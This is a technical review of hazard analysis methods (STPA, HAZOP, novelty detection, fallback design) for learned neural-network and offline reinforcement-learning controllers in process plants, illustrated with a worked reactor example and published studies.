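A context table makes the search for contexts systematic. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) sets out a formal procedure for STPA, using a train's door controller as the example. The slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* show a context table for the command to open the doors. It covers five conditions: whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, whether the train is at a platform, whether something blocks the door, and whether the door is already open. Analysts judge whether the command would be hazardous in each combination of these conditions. With two values per condition, the table has 32 rows.

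For the example reactor, the action could be a 10% cut in the coolant setpoint, and the conditions feed and preheat.

| Temperature after a 10% coolant cut | Preheat 5 °C low | Preheat normal | Preheat 5 °C high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed 10% low | 81 °C | 84 °C | 87 °C |
| Feed normal | 85 °C | 88 °C | 91 °C |
| Feed 10% high | 89 °C | 92 °C | 95 °C |

In a HAZOP row that applied "less" to the coolant at normal conditions, the reactor would reach only 88 °C, below the alarm. The context table lists four hazardous contexts for the same cut in coolant, and in one of them the reactor passes the trip temperature of 94 °C. If the team adds two more actions, holding the coolant at normal and raising it by 10%, the table has 27 combinations, of which nine are hazardous, five because the reactor is too hot and four because it is too cold.

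The table grows very fast as conditions are added. Four more would be reasonable, such as fouling, catalyst activity, feed grade and coolant supply temperature. With three levels each, they raise the number of combinations from 27 to 2,187, which would take a team about 36 hours at one minute per combination. With five levels for everything, including the action, there are 78,125 combinations, which would take about 33 working weeks. The table would still leave out the plant's recent history, which may well affect both the reactor and the network.

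*XSTAMPP 2.0* describes a tool that generates context tables with an algorithm from combinatorial testing. Such algorithms commonly choose a small set of rows that includes every pair of values for any two quantities. For seven quantities at three levels, 18 rows are enough. But the 95 °C case requires three values together (low coolant, high feed and high preheat), so the set may not include it.

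Analysts also have to reduce continuous conditions to a few levels before tabulating them. *FSTPA-I*, a formal version of this part of STPA, covers only variables with a finite set of values, on the grounds that this is usually the case early in design. For the example reactor, the extreme levels are enough to find the highest temperature because the formula is linear. A real exothermic reactor could be most dangerous between two levels.

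Without a formula to fill in the results, a team on a real plant would need expert judgement or a simulator. With a simulator, the exercise starts to become a search for failures by testing. The table shows where a coolant cut would be dangerous, which is enough to write a constraint, but it doesn't show whether the network would ever make that cut.

### STPA on neural networks

The published analysis that comes closest to covering a learned controller with plant-style protection is from aviation. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) examined a planned flight test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation behind a crewed one. A filter checks every command and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe alternative. A separate monitor hands control to a human safety pilot if the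 aircraft leaves its permitted envelope. A plant could have much the same arrangement, with a limit checker, a trip and an operator.

The analysis produced useful findings about the system around the network. It showed that the design needed extra signals, including status reports from the network to the pilot. It also showed that someone must check the aircraft's position before switching the system on, because an aircraft already too close to a boundary may be impossible to keep inside it. The same kind of check makes sense for a reactor that is at 88 °C and warming when an operator hands it to the controller.

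Hobbs and colleagues list only four entries for the network's own commands. The network could give a command that leads to a collision or another hazard, give no command, give one too early or too late, or fail to record its data. The first entry lists results but no flight conditions, a mistake that Leveson and Thomas warn against. The only cause it gives is training that does not consider safety constraints. This lack of detail is partly defensible, because the filter is supposed to catch an unsafe command in any context, and Hobbs and colleagues describe the tables as work in progress. The entry would be of almost no use for a plant without such a filter.

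The network has no duration entry either, although the same team identified conditions that become riskier the longer they last. For example, an aircraft may cross another's jet wash quickly without trouble but can lose control if it lingers there.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers, many of them on autonomous vehicles. None of the systems it lists is a process plant. Only two of the papers modelled how people developed the system as well as how it operated, and none looked inside a machine learning component. The paper then adapts STPA for learning-enabled systems, roughly as HILLS adapted HAZOP.

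Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for both. In its main case study, an emergency braking system that uses reinforcement learning, the developer is treated as a controller whose commands include the reward function and the training settings. "Incomplete reward function design" is then an unsafe control action. This is useful for a plant team, which can list the reward that led the example controller to save coolant and run hot, name the developer as its source, and write a constraint on the developer.

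The entries inside the network, such as a kernel size that is too large, are as hard to use as the corresponding entries in HILLS. Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as comprehensive in finding hazards and ordinary STPA as partial, but these are their own judgements and they give no counts. They compared DeepSTPA with another team's published analysis of emergency braking. They also rate DeepSTPA as high in cost and difficulty, and ordinary STPA as low in both.

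### RL-STPA and the drone

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, look for dangerous contexts by experiment. Because a network trained end to end has no internal parts to draw in a control structure, they divide its task into subtasks, using phases in time, groups of states in which the network shows similar activation patterns, and expert judgement. They still train the network on the whole task, but test it on each subtask separately, with a score that covers only that subtask.

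Within each subtask they look for four types of unsafe action: the wrong magnitude, the wrong timing, a missing action, and an action of the right type in the wrong context. This list gives magnitude its own type and drops duration. They then disturb the simulation to see what fails. The proposed disturbances include sensor noise, a blocked field of view, delayed readings, slow actuators, wind, fog and moving obstacles, each over a set range. For example, up to half the field of view can be blocked, and the actuators can lag by up to five time steps.

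Their case study is a simulated drone that delivers a package through a forest. It must stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles and drop the package within 0.5 m of its target. After 20 million training steps, they divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They report results only for obstacle avoidance, over 20 runs.

| Wind speed | Runs in which the drone avoided the obstacle |
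|---|---|
| Still air | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With three trees instead of one, success in still air was 90%. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to wrong magnitude, because the drone avoided the tree too weakly or, in wind, sometimes too strongly. They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s, around obstacles like those it was trained on.

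That conclusion is too generous. Twenty successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. In still air, the drone also came within 0.25 m of the tree, which the study defines as a hazard, but the runs still counted as successes because it did not crash.

The proposed remedies were extra training at each wind level and a larger penalty for flying too close, but the paper does not report whether they worked. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge other limits. People still have to define the subtasks, the tests show correlations but not why the network acts as it does, and the simulator may differ from reality. Thorough testing also takes a lot of computing. Above all, the method is not guaranteed to find every loss scenario and may miss rare ones.

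Subtasks help with continuous outputs. "Obstacle avoidance" is a behaviour made up of many commands, so it makes sense to say that the drone failed to provide it. A plant team could similarly define "compensate for a feed increase" as one action of the example controller. The twenty minutes of unchanged coolant would then be a late response, and the analysts would have less to argue about. Start-up and shutdown divide into phases like the drone's mission, but the team would have to use operating regimes for months of ordinary running, which has no such phases.

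### Are the four categories exhaustive?

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete", and Qi and colleagues repeat the claim. It is probably true but not very interesting, because a controller either gives a command or doesn't at any moment, so "provided" and "not provided" already cover every case. A late command was "not provided" when the plant needed it, and a command that lasts too long is still "provided" after it should have stopped. The slides on the train doors use only those two categories.

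A list can be complete in this sense and still leave people unsure which category an unsafe control action belongs in. Leveson and Thomas put the wrong magnitude under "provided". Senczyszyn and colleagues make it a separate type in their method, but put it under "stopped too soon, applied too long" in their table for the drone. This does no harm within one review, but it makes comparing two lists, or counting the findings in each, harder.

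The bigger problem is that the list can miss entries even when the set of categories is complete. The team has to begin with the right hazards and commands. If its control structure omits the operator's ability to change the controller's limits, applying the categories won't reveal that command. The categories also apply to one command at a time, so a dangerous pair of commands appears only if someone thinks to write one as the context of the other.

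Loss scenarios are even less systematic. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, quotes the complaint that identifying unsafe control actions works well but the scenario step "feels ad-hoc", and proposes a more formal structure that would help reviewers find gaps. This step is harder for a learned controller. STPA normally separates a controller's process model, which is its representation of the plant, from the control algorithm that acts on it, but a network's weights usually mix the two. Analysts may therefore be unable to tell whether an unsafe action came from a wrong estimate of the load or a bad response to a correct one.

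The list of possible contexts is open-ended. Leveson and Thomas allow a context to include the environment, the state of the process or controller, earlier actions and parameter values. The example controller's moves on the night of the unrecorded feed grade are easy to classify as "provided", but to list them beforehand, someone would have had to think of a feed that made them unsafe. "A feed absent from the training data" would not have been enough, because the heat the feed gives off makes the moves dangerous.

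## What happens when the plant enters a state absent from the training data?

A neural network gives an output for any readings it receives, however little they resemble its training data. Unless engineers have added a separate check, the operator's screen shows no warning when the plant leaves the range covered by that data. Nobody then has evidence of whether the controller's next actions will be good, useless or dangerous.

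Most historians lack the same few regimes, however, so a team can at least name them in advance.

### What the historian leaves out

Some regimes are missing from the training data because they are short. A plant that starts up twice a year, for 12 hours each time, spends about 0.3% of the year starting up, and two years of data contain four start-ups. Shutdowns are about as rare. Grade changes, in which the plant switches from one product specification to another, happen more often, but there may be only a few records of any particular switch.

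People also run these transitions largely by hand. In *HOFLON*, Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025) describe start-ups and grade changes as the work of a few expert operators, many of whom are retiring. The data historian records the moves they make from the control room, but not the laboratory phone call that prompted a move or a valve someone turned by hand out on the plant.

Other gaps depend on the season or the age of the equipment. Records from October to April contain no summer coolant temperatures, and records from the months after a clean contain no fouled heat exchangers. Low load may occur only when the product sells badly. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) acknowledges that its model does not explicitly cover biofilm growth, planned maintenance or seasonal change. Even long records can cover a narrow range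 of conditions. According to *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), data centre logs show little variety because routine rules made most of the decisions.

Instrument failures are worse than absent from the training data, because the historian stores the false readings as if they were true. If a temperature sensor sticks at 84 °C while the reactor warms, the record shows a normal reactor with some unusual coolant adjustments.

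The records are poorest for near-accidents. Operators and the trip keep the example reactor away from high temperatures, so there are few readings between 89 and 94 °C and almost none above 94 °C with the feed running. Nearly every recorded excursion ends well, because a person or the trip intervened. If the network has no input for the intervention, such as an operator opening a bypass valve by hand, it can learn that a reactor at 91 °C cools down by itself.

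Storage removes more detail. Many data historians save a new value only when the reading has moved by more than a set tolerance, then draw straight lines between the saved values. With a tolerance of 1 °C, an oscillation of 0.8 °C disappears. Averaging also hides deviations. If the temperature is 93 °C for ten minutes and 84 °C for the rest of the hour, the hourly average is 85.5 °C. Developers may then delete "bad" periods. A common cleaning rule drops readings more than three standard deviations from the mean, which removes everything above 87 °C if the mean is 84 °C and the standard deviation is 1 °C.

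In *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) thinned a year of logs from a water treatment plant in Alberta. They cut 480 sensor channels to 142 inputs by discarding channels with constant values or consistently missing data, and kept one reading in ten. This was reasonable for their purpose, prediction, but a controller may need a channel that stayed constant all year, such as one for an emergency coolant valve. No published study appears to have measured how much compression or cleaning changes the behaviour of a learned controller.

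### What a network does outside its data

When the plant is far from any state in the training data, a network's output depends more on the network's design than on how the plant behaves. Many networks use units whose output continues in a straight line, so a controller that learned to add coolant as feed rises will probably keep adding the same amount for each unit of extra feed. Others use units whose output levels off. An exothermic reactor may need disproportionately more coolant as it warms, in which case both kinds of network would supply too little.

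A neural controller can remain stable in states outside its training data. *End-to-End Low-Level Neural Control of an Industrial-Grade 6D Magnetic Levitation System* (2025) tested one trained on another controller's demonstrations. It stayed stable at rotation angles 2.5 times larger than any in its data, but it was much less accurate there, reaching up to 12.8° when the command was 8°.

How far the state lies outside the training data also matters. *An actively trained neural operator for near-explicit atmospheric chemistry* (2026) tested a network that simulates chemical reactions in air. For 25 new mixtures, with conditions such as temperature kept inside the training range, the median error rose only from 1.9% to 3.3%, although one simulation diverged. Under more extreme conditions, the network still reproduced the main trends but was not reliable far beyond its training range.

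A simulator fitted to plant records can fail sooner. Coblin and colleagues ran two neural network models of the water plant forward, feeding each prediction back in as the next starting point, and both tended to collapse after 50 to 100 steps. A nearest-neighbour model, which only replays changes found in the records, gave realistic membrane pressures over 30,000 steps. But it cannot produce a state absent from the records, so a controller trained inside it would never encounter one.

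The controller can also move the plant into states absent from the training data, even when the feed and weather are normal. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, points out that a network trained on old records changes which states the plant visits once it controls the plant. If the previous controller kept the example reactor between 83 and 85 °C, and the new one runs it at 87 °C to save coolant, the reactor operates every day where the network has the least training data.

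### Why learning from fixed data overrates untried moves

Many reinforcement learning methods estimate a value for each possible move, which is the total score the controller can expect if it makes that move now. The controller picks the move with the highest estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the controller learns only from fixed records, and some of its estimates are for moves that nobody ever made.

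Suppose operators never cut coolant by more than 3% when feed to the example reactor was 5% above normal. The reactor reached 87.2 °C at most, no alarm sounded, and each 1% cut scored half a point for saved coolant. A network that extends this pattern predicts a score of five points for a 10% cut, which makes it the best move available. But with that cut, the reactor would settle at 90 °C, above the alarm temperature.

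This is extrapolation error, and picking the move with the highest estimate makes it worse. If the network produces estimates for twenty untried moves, some will be too low and others too high, and the controller will tend to choose one that is too high. Devarakonda and colleagues say that a policy quickly exploits the false peaks in the estimates.

Training also spreads the error to earlier states. A typical method moves each estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of move a′ in the next state s′, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9, an overestimate of five points in one state adds 4.5 to the estimate for the state before it, and about 4 to the one before that. A controller practising in an accurate simulator would eventually try the cut, set off the alarm and correct the estimate, but fixed records don't show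 what happens after the cut, so the error remains.

*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) distinguishes overrating untried moves from meeting unfamiliar states after installation. The distinction is useful to a review team because a controller can overrate an untried move even when the plant is in an ordinary state, and a check of the plant's condition alone would miss this.

Two common remedies are conservative Q-learning, which Bloor and colleagues explain, and implicit Q-learning. The first deliberately lowers the estimated value of moves outside the records, while the second never estimates the value of an unrecorded move during training. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit Q-learning with imitation of the recorded moves. Both methods used neural networks trained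 on 100 simulated runs per task on a polymerisation reactor. A score of 0 matches the worst recorded run and 100 the best.

| Task | Average of the records | Imitation | Implicit Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 39.4 | 41.2 | 98.6 |
| Grade change to a hotter, lower-polymer setting | 52.6 | 72.6 | 89.0 |
| Grade change back | 41.4 | 4.7 | 88.4 |

Imitation did badly on the last task mainly because it copied the sluggish control that dominated the records, so staying close to the data doesn't guarantee good control. But all the tests used the same three tasks as the training records, so the high scores do not show how either controller would perform with a fouled exchanger or a new feed.

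Some evidence comes from real plants. Bloor and colleagues cite a distillation column whose temperature controller learned from historical data before further tuning on the plant. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites energy savings of 14 to 21% from offline learning in a working data centre.

When checking a new controller against old records, a reviewer most wants to check the moves that would differ from the recorded ones. The standard method reweights recorded results by how likely the new controller was to make the same moves. As Bloor and colleagues explain, most industrial controllers always make the same move in the same state, so wherever the new controller would do something different, the weight is zero and the records give no useful estimate.

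### A start-up learned from 100 runs

The clearest experiment on overrated moves in a process plant is a simulation at Imperial College London, reported in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (Chan, Evripidou and colleagues, 2026). It builds on the HOFLON controller. The task is to start up a polymerisation reactor and hold it at 350 K by adjusting the initiator feed (the chemical that starts the reaction) and the coolant temperature every 30 minutes for 100 hours.

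The records came from 100 start-ups under conventional controllers with varied tuning. The coolant stayed between 340 and 344 K in all of them, but the learned controller could choose any temperature from 280 to 400 K. A critic model estimated the score for each possible move, assuming that conventional control resumed afterwards. The researchers ran each version 15 times, with and without a penalty for moves unlike those in the records.

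| Critic | Penalty for unfamiliar moves | Failed start-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | None | 4 of 15 |
| Decision trees | Original HOFLON penalty | 0 of 15 |
| Gaussian process | None | 13 of 15 |
| Gaussian process | Three times the critic's own uncertainty | 0 of 15 |

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each estimate. Far from its data, this one estimated the average recorded score, which was evidently better than its estimates for familiar moves. In the 13 failures, the controller set the coolant to 400 K after about ten hours, and the reactor temperature ran away to more than 550 K. With the penalty, the temperature never exceeded 356 K, and the median score was better than the best of the 100 recorded runs.

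The critic would have passed an ordinary accuracy test, since it explained about 98% of the variation in scores on recorded runs held back from training. A second Gaussian process with different settings was just as accurate on those runs. Without the penalty, it failed all 15 start-ups, but differently from the first. Its estimates became flat, so the controller mostly kept its previous move and left the polymer concentration well short of its target. Accuracy on held-back records measures performance only on the kinds of moves that people made, where neither critic failed.

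A much narrower coolant limit would have blocked the move to 400 K without any statistics. This is probably the most useful finding for a review team. The team should compare the controller's permitted range with the range in the records before trying anything more complicated.

The experiment has limits. The critics were not neural networks, the simulated plant never changed apart from measurement noise, and the researchers chose the size of the Gaussian process penalty using the same noise sequences they reported results on. The amount of data is also generous, since a plant that starts up twice a year would need 50 years to record 100 start-ups.

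### Detecting an unfamiliar state

Checking that each reading lies within its recorded range is a sensible start, but it misses unfamiliar combinations of readings. Suppose feed and coolant flow in the example reactor's records each have a standard deviation of 3%, with a correlation of 0.95 because more feed needs more coolant. If feed is 4.5% above average and coolant is 4.5% below, each is only 1.5 standard deviations from its mean, which is unremarkable, but the records contain almost no cases of feed that high with coolant that low.

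The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a combination is, given how the variables normally move together. For two variables with correlation ρ, measured in standard deviations from their means as x and y, the squared distance is

D² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

With x = 1.5, y = −1.5 and ρ = 0.95, the squared distance is 8.775 / 0.0975 = 90. If the records follow a two-dimensional bell curve, 99% of them have a squared distance below 9.2, so a detector with that limit would flag the pair. The table gives the result for this and other states.

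| Feed | Coolant | Preheat | Squared distance for feed and coolant | Flagged? | Reactor temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4.5% | −4.5% | Normal | 90 | Yes | 87.6 °C |
| −4.5% | +4.5% | Normal | 90 | Yes | 80.4 °C |
| +4.5% | +4.5% | Normal | 2.3 | No | 84 °C |
| +10% | +10% | Normal | 11.4 | Yes | 84 °C |
| Normal | Normal | +5 °C | 0 | No | 87 °C |

A novelty detector can flag a harmless change and miss one that heats the reactor. Raising feed and coolant together by 10% triggers the detector but leaves the reactor at 84 °C. Extra preheat warms the reactor by 3 °C, but the detector misses it because it doesn't measure preheat. Adding preheat to the calculation would fix that case, but it wouldn't help with a new feed grade that no instrument on the plant can identify.

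Chan and colleagues also found that unfamiliar states were not necessarily dangerous. By their measure, the tree-based controller with its original penalty spent about 35% of the first 20 hours outside the range of the records, yet none of its 15 start-ups failed. If a detector had handed control to an operator each time the controller left that range, the operator would soon have stopped taking the detector seriously.

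Even in normal running, a 99% limit falsely flags 1% of readings, or about 14 a day at one reading a minute. The bell curve also poorly describes a plant with several regimes. If a plant makes two grades at quite different settings, it hardly ever runs near the average of the two, but a single Mahalanobis distance is smallest there, so that point counts as the most normal. A separate reference for each regime avoids this, provided somebody has labelled the regimes correctly.

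Slow drift can pass unnoticed if engineers keep updating the reference. Suppose fouling makes the example reactor need 0.5% more coolant each week at the same feed. A fixed reference would flag this after about six weeks. If engineers re-centre the reference on current operation every four weeks, coolant never moves more than 2% from the centre, the squared distance stays below 5, and no alarm sounds. After 16 weeks coolant is 8% above its original level, and the controller has only 2% left before its limit. The drawback of a fixed reference is that its alarm, once triggered, continues until someone cleans the exchanger. It is probably better to keep the fixed reference for maintenance staff and use the updated one to decide whether to switch controllers.

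In *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, Saxena and Scheinker (2026) applied the idea to a simulated particle accelerator. A learned controller sets the strengths of 22 magnets. A second network compresses 16,000 numbers describing the beam into three, and the system uses their Mahalanobis distance to determine whether to keep the learned controller in charge. The researchers then moved one magnet by up to a metre, which never happened in training. The distance rose gradually, from roughly 2 to 4 for familiar beams to 5 or 6 for the largest movements. Since there is no natural point at which to switch, Saxena and Scheinker treat the threshold as something to calibrate. With a low threshold the system switches early, while a high one may leave the learned controller in charge for too long.

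A team can also set the threshold by harm. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) does this for an electricity network. It uses test data to find states in which the learned controller does much worse than a reference controller, then sets the threshold so that the detector misses only a chosen fraction of them. Harm is the right basis for the threshold, but this method needs examples of harmful states, which a plant's records mostly lack, so a team would have to get them from a physics-based simulator.

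### Turning regimes into entries

A team can work from named regimes instead of a general warning about unfamiliar states. For each regime, the team needs to know how the plant enters it, what would detect it, and who or what takes over. These entries might suit the example reactor.

| Regime | How the plant enters it | What detects it | What takes over | What could be wrong with that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
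| Start-up | Operator begins the sequence | Sequence step in the control system | Operator with a written procedure | Nobody on shift has done one recently |
| Shutdown | Operator or trip stops the feed | Feed valve position | Automatic shutdown sequence | Learned controller may still be writing setpoints |
| Low load | Planner cuts feed below 80% | Feed flow meter | Conventional loops | Their tuning may suit only normal load |
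| Grade change | Operator switches feed tanks | Tank valve position | Operator with a recipe | Laboratory result may arrive too late |
| Hot weather | Coolant supply warms up | Supply temperature sensor | Conventional temperature loop | Coolant valve may already be fully open |
| Fouled exchanger | Deposits build up over months | Coolant needed at a given feed, compared with a clean exchanger | Conventional loop, with a lower feed limit | Somebody has to set the new limit |
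| Failed temperature sensor | Sensor sticks or drifts | Disagreement with a second sensor | Operator using the second sensor | A conventional loop may read the failed one |
| Manual operation | Operator takes over one valve | Mode signal in the control system | Operator | Learned controller may keep moving the other two |
| Near-accident | Any cause | Temperature above 89 °C | Operator, then the trip at 94 °C | Operator may have very little time |

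Most of these detectors need no statistics. A valve position or sequence step identifies the regime more reliably than a distance calculation, and often earlier, because the tank valve moves before the new feed reaches the reactor. A novelty detector is most useful for regimes that nobody named, and it needs its own row in the deviation list.

These rows describe causes, so the team still has to link each one to a deviation in the controller's moves. For low load, the deviation might be "coolant stays at its normal-load setting", which the team can check in a simulator or a supervised trial. For an unnamed regime, the team can only assume that the controller may make any move its limits allow.

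For some regimes, the best entry in the deviation list is a ban on using the network. If the historian contains only four start-ups, the control system can be set to keep the network from taking over until the reactor has been steady for an hour. The owner loses some of the benefit, because better control could prevent the most off-specification product during start-ups and grade changes. Evidence from a good simulator might later justify lifting the ban one regime at a time.

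### Does the fallback suit the regime?

Conventional controllers are also designed for a limited range of conditions, so "revert to conventional control" is not always an adequate safeguard. Suppose a heatwave makes the example reactor settle 8 °C hotter at the same settings, and the coolant valve can supply only 10% more flow. A conventional temperature loop opens the valve fully and gets the reactor down to 88 °C, with no cooling in reserve. Cutting the feed by 10% would bring it back to 84 °C, but the loop has no control over the feed, so it is the wrong fallback for a heatwave even when it works as designed.

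Model predictive control can adjust both, but if engineers fitted its model to the same historian data, it lacks the same regimes as the neural network. The electricity network's fallback is an optimiser that uses the network's physical equations. It does not depend on past operation in the same way, but the equations must still describe the equipment correctly.

Saxena and Scheinker's fallback makes small trial changes and keeps those that improve a measured score. It needs no model and can follow a changing system, but it is slower when there are many magnets to adjust and may settle on a poor solution. On a reactor, it would mean experimenting just as the plant entered an unfamiliar state.

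Holding the last setpoints is simple and reasonable while the plant is steady. If the reactor is already warming because the network cut the coolant, holding them will not restore it. A trip stops the feed but leaves unreacted material in a cold reactor, and that material could still react and release heat if the reactor warms up.

Operators are usually the best fallback for start-ups and grade changes because they have done them before. Their skill will fade if the learned controller takes over that work, and the plant loses it altogether through the retirements that Durkin and colleagues describe in *HOFLON*. Conventional start-ups are also not always safer. Of the 100 in Chan and colleagues' records, four scored low enough to count as failures by the standard applied to the learned controllers.

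Some systems decide when to switch controllers by predicting future states. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes work by Musau and colleagues in which software calculates the states a system could reach within a short time, and passes control to a safety controller if any are unsafe. Unfamiliar but harmless states therefore don't trigger a switch. The method requires a model that stays accurate in unfamiliar states, and it must predict far enough ahead for the fallback to act, since a two-minute warning is little use if a reactor takes ten minutes to respond to coolant.

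The team also has to decide when to return control to the learned controller. With a single threshold, a plant operating near the limit could change controllers every few minutes, and each change could disturb the reactor. A stricter rule for returning prevents this. For example, the team could switch the learned controller out when the squared distance passes 9.2 and back in only after the distance has stayed below 5 for an hour. If the cause was fouling or a new feed grade, an operator should probably approve the return as well, since the distance may have fallen only because someone updated the reference.

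## How can moves that are safe one at a time be dangerous together?

A learned controller can overheat the example reactor in a completely familiar state without breaking any of its limits. Each limit covers one variable, but the reactor's temperature depends on all three variables. With one variable at its hotter limit, the reactor reaches 87 or 88 °C, but the limits also allow the following combinations.

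| Feed | Coolant | Preheat | Reactor temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10% | Normal | +5 °C | 91 °C |
| Normal | −10% | +5 °C | 91 °C |
| +10% | −10% | Normal | 92 °C |
| +10% | −10% | +5 °C | 95 °C |

Any two of the heating moves take the reactor past its alarm at 89 °C, and all three take it past the trip at 94 °C. A commissioning test that moved one variable at a time would not reveal this problem.

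If the controller picked combinations at random within its limits, about 9% of them would bring the reactor to the alarm or beyond. But a trained controller doesn't pick at random. If feed earns money, coolant costs money and preheat comes from free waste heat, the hottest combination is also the most profitable, so a controller trained on profit alone would choose it.

The formula also assumes that each variable has the same effect regardless of the others' values, but in a real reactor the variables interact. Suppose each degree of preheat adds 0.6 °C at normal feed but 0.8 °C when feed is 10% higher, because there is more material to react. The three moves together would then give 96 °C, and no test at normal feed would reveal the extra degree.

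Separate limits can turn a sound plan into a bad one. Suppose a heatwave adds 5 °C, and the controller requests 10% more feed and 22.5% more coolant, which would hold the reactor at 84 °C. The limit cuts the coolant increase to 10% but allows the full feed increase, so the reactor reaches 89 °C. A controller trained with those limits would probably have learned to request less feed, but engineers may tighten the limits after training.

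### Moves that cancel

Two moves can be dangerous together when one hides the effect of the other, which is called masking. If feed and coolant both rise by 10%, the reactor stays at 84 °C and the temperature chart shows no change, but the controller has no spare cooling left.

Extra feed needs extra coolant, so the controller has done nothing obviously wrong. But if a disturbance adds 5 °C after the masked move, the reactor reaches the alarm unless the controller or an operator cuts the feed. Starting from normal coolant flow, the controller could have offset 4 °C of that rise and held the reactor at 85 °C.

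Masking also changes other rows of the worksheet. In the ordinary HAZOP entry for the coolant line, a flow 20% below normal leaves the reactor at 92 °C, between the alarm and the trip. With feed 10% higher, the same flow gives 96 °C, and the reactor may trip before the operator can respond to the alarm.

To list masking as a deviation, a team has to include a reserve in the design intent, such as "keep at least 3% of the coolant range available". Without this reserve, a reactor at 84 °C meets the design intent.

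### Strongly directional plants

In some plants, one combination of small moves has a far larger effect than another of the same size. The best-documented case is high-purity distillation. *Robust Control of Ill-Conditioned Plants* (Skogestad, Morari and Doyle, 1988) analyses it with a simple model of a column. The column splits an equal mixture of a light and a heavy component into a top product that is 99% light and a bottom product that is 1% light. The controller sets the reflux (liquid flowing back into the top) and the boilup (vapour rising from the bottom). The table applies the paper's steady-state gains to moves equal to 0.5% of the feed flow.

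| Move | Light component in top product | Light component in bottom product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| More reflux | 99.4% | 1.5% |
| More boilup | 98.6% | 0.5% |
| More reflux and more boilup | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| More reflux and less boilup | 99.9% | 2.1% |

Raising both flows together has almost no effect, but moving them in opposite directions doubles the impurity in the bottom product. Opposite moves change how much material leaves at each end. The amount of top product has to roughly match the amount of light component in the feed, so any imbalance spoils one of the products. The plant's strongest response is about 142 times its weakest response to moves of the same size, a ratio called the condition number.

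To make both products purer, a controller has to raise both flows a lot while keeping the difference between them tiny. Skogestad and colleagues simulated a controller that did this by inverting the plant model. It worked well with exact flows. They then made the reflux change 20% too large and the boilup change 20% too small, which they consider a reasonable error for process control. When the controller was used to change only the top product, both compositions moved by about six times the intended amount before they settled. Two simple, separate control loops tolerated the errors but responded very slowly in the weak direction.

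Skogestad and Morari used a more realistic model in *LV-Control of a high-purity distillation column* (1988). They also rejected a controller that relied on exact cancellation, but found other linear controllers that performed acceptably.

A network could learn the same fragile strategy if its simulator always delivered exactly the flow the network commanded. The review team should therefore ask whether the developers included valve and flow errors in training. It should also ask where they tested the controller, because directionality changes with the operating point. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) reports condition numbers from 150 to 6,800 on a standard column model of the same kind, with the highest at low feed.

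An impure product is usually a quality problem, not an accident. But the same mechanism applies in a reactor where large heating and cooling effects nearly cancel, so a small error in either one changes the temperature.

### One deviation at a time

HAZOP worksheets are poorly suited to joint moves. Each cell of the matrix that Crawley describes pairs one parameter with one guide word. BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), the British printing of the first edition of IEC 61882, has teams examine single deviations first and suggests fault tree analysis for assessing several at once. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back through the combinations that could cause it. The standard also warns that HAZOP considers parts of a system individually, although a serious hazard sometimes involves several parts.

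Many teams go further and exclude "double jeopardy", in which two independent causes occur at the same time. The Process Improvement Institute, a process safety training firm, gives the example of someone adding too much catalyst just as the agitator fails. It says that the rule exists to save time, and that a plant with enough safeguards against each cause very likely has enough against both. It also puts the chance of truly simultaneous causes at about 1 in 10,000 per year.

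That figure is plausible for unrelated faults. If two faults each happen once in ten years and take a day to repair, they overlap about once in 18,000 years.

The rule has critics even for unrelated faults. NOPSEMA (2022), Australia's offshore safety regulator, wants hazard identification to recognise that combinations of failures can occur even when they appear highly unlikely. Inspektor's *Przeoczone zagrozenie* (2025), an article from Poland's technical inspection office, quotes the argument that each combination is extremely improbable, but there are so many that at least one is quite likely to occur. If 1,000 possible pairs each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in a year, the chance of at least one occurring that year is nearly 10%. The Process Improvement Institute itself describes an explosion in which two initiating events coincided. The HAZOP team had dismissed that coincidence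 as not credible, so nobody had sized the relief valve for it.

### Why a joint move is a single cause

The double jeopardy rule does not cover joint moves by one controller, even on a strict reading. In *Seven Deadly Sins*, Flower and Wills quote the version in API 521, the American Petroleum Institute's standard for pressure relief. That version treats causes as unrelated if "no process or mechanical or electrical linkages exist among them", or if enough time separates them. A network that calculates feed, coolant and preheat from the same readings in the same minute links all three.

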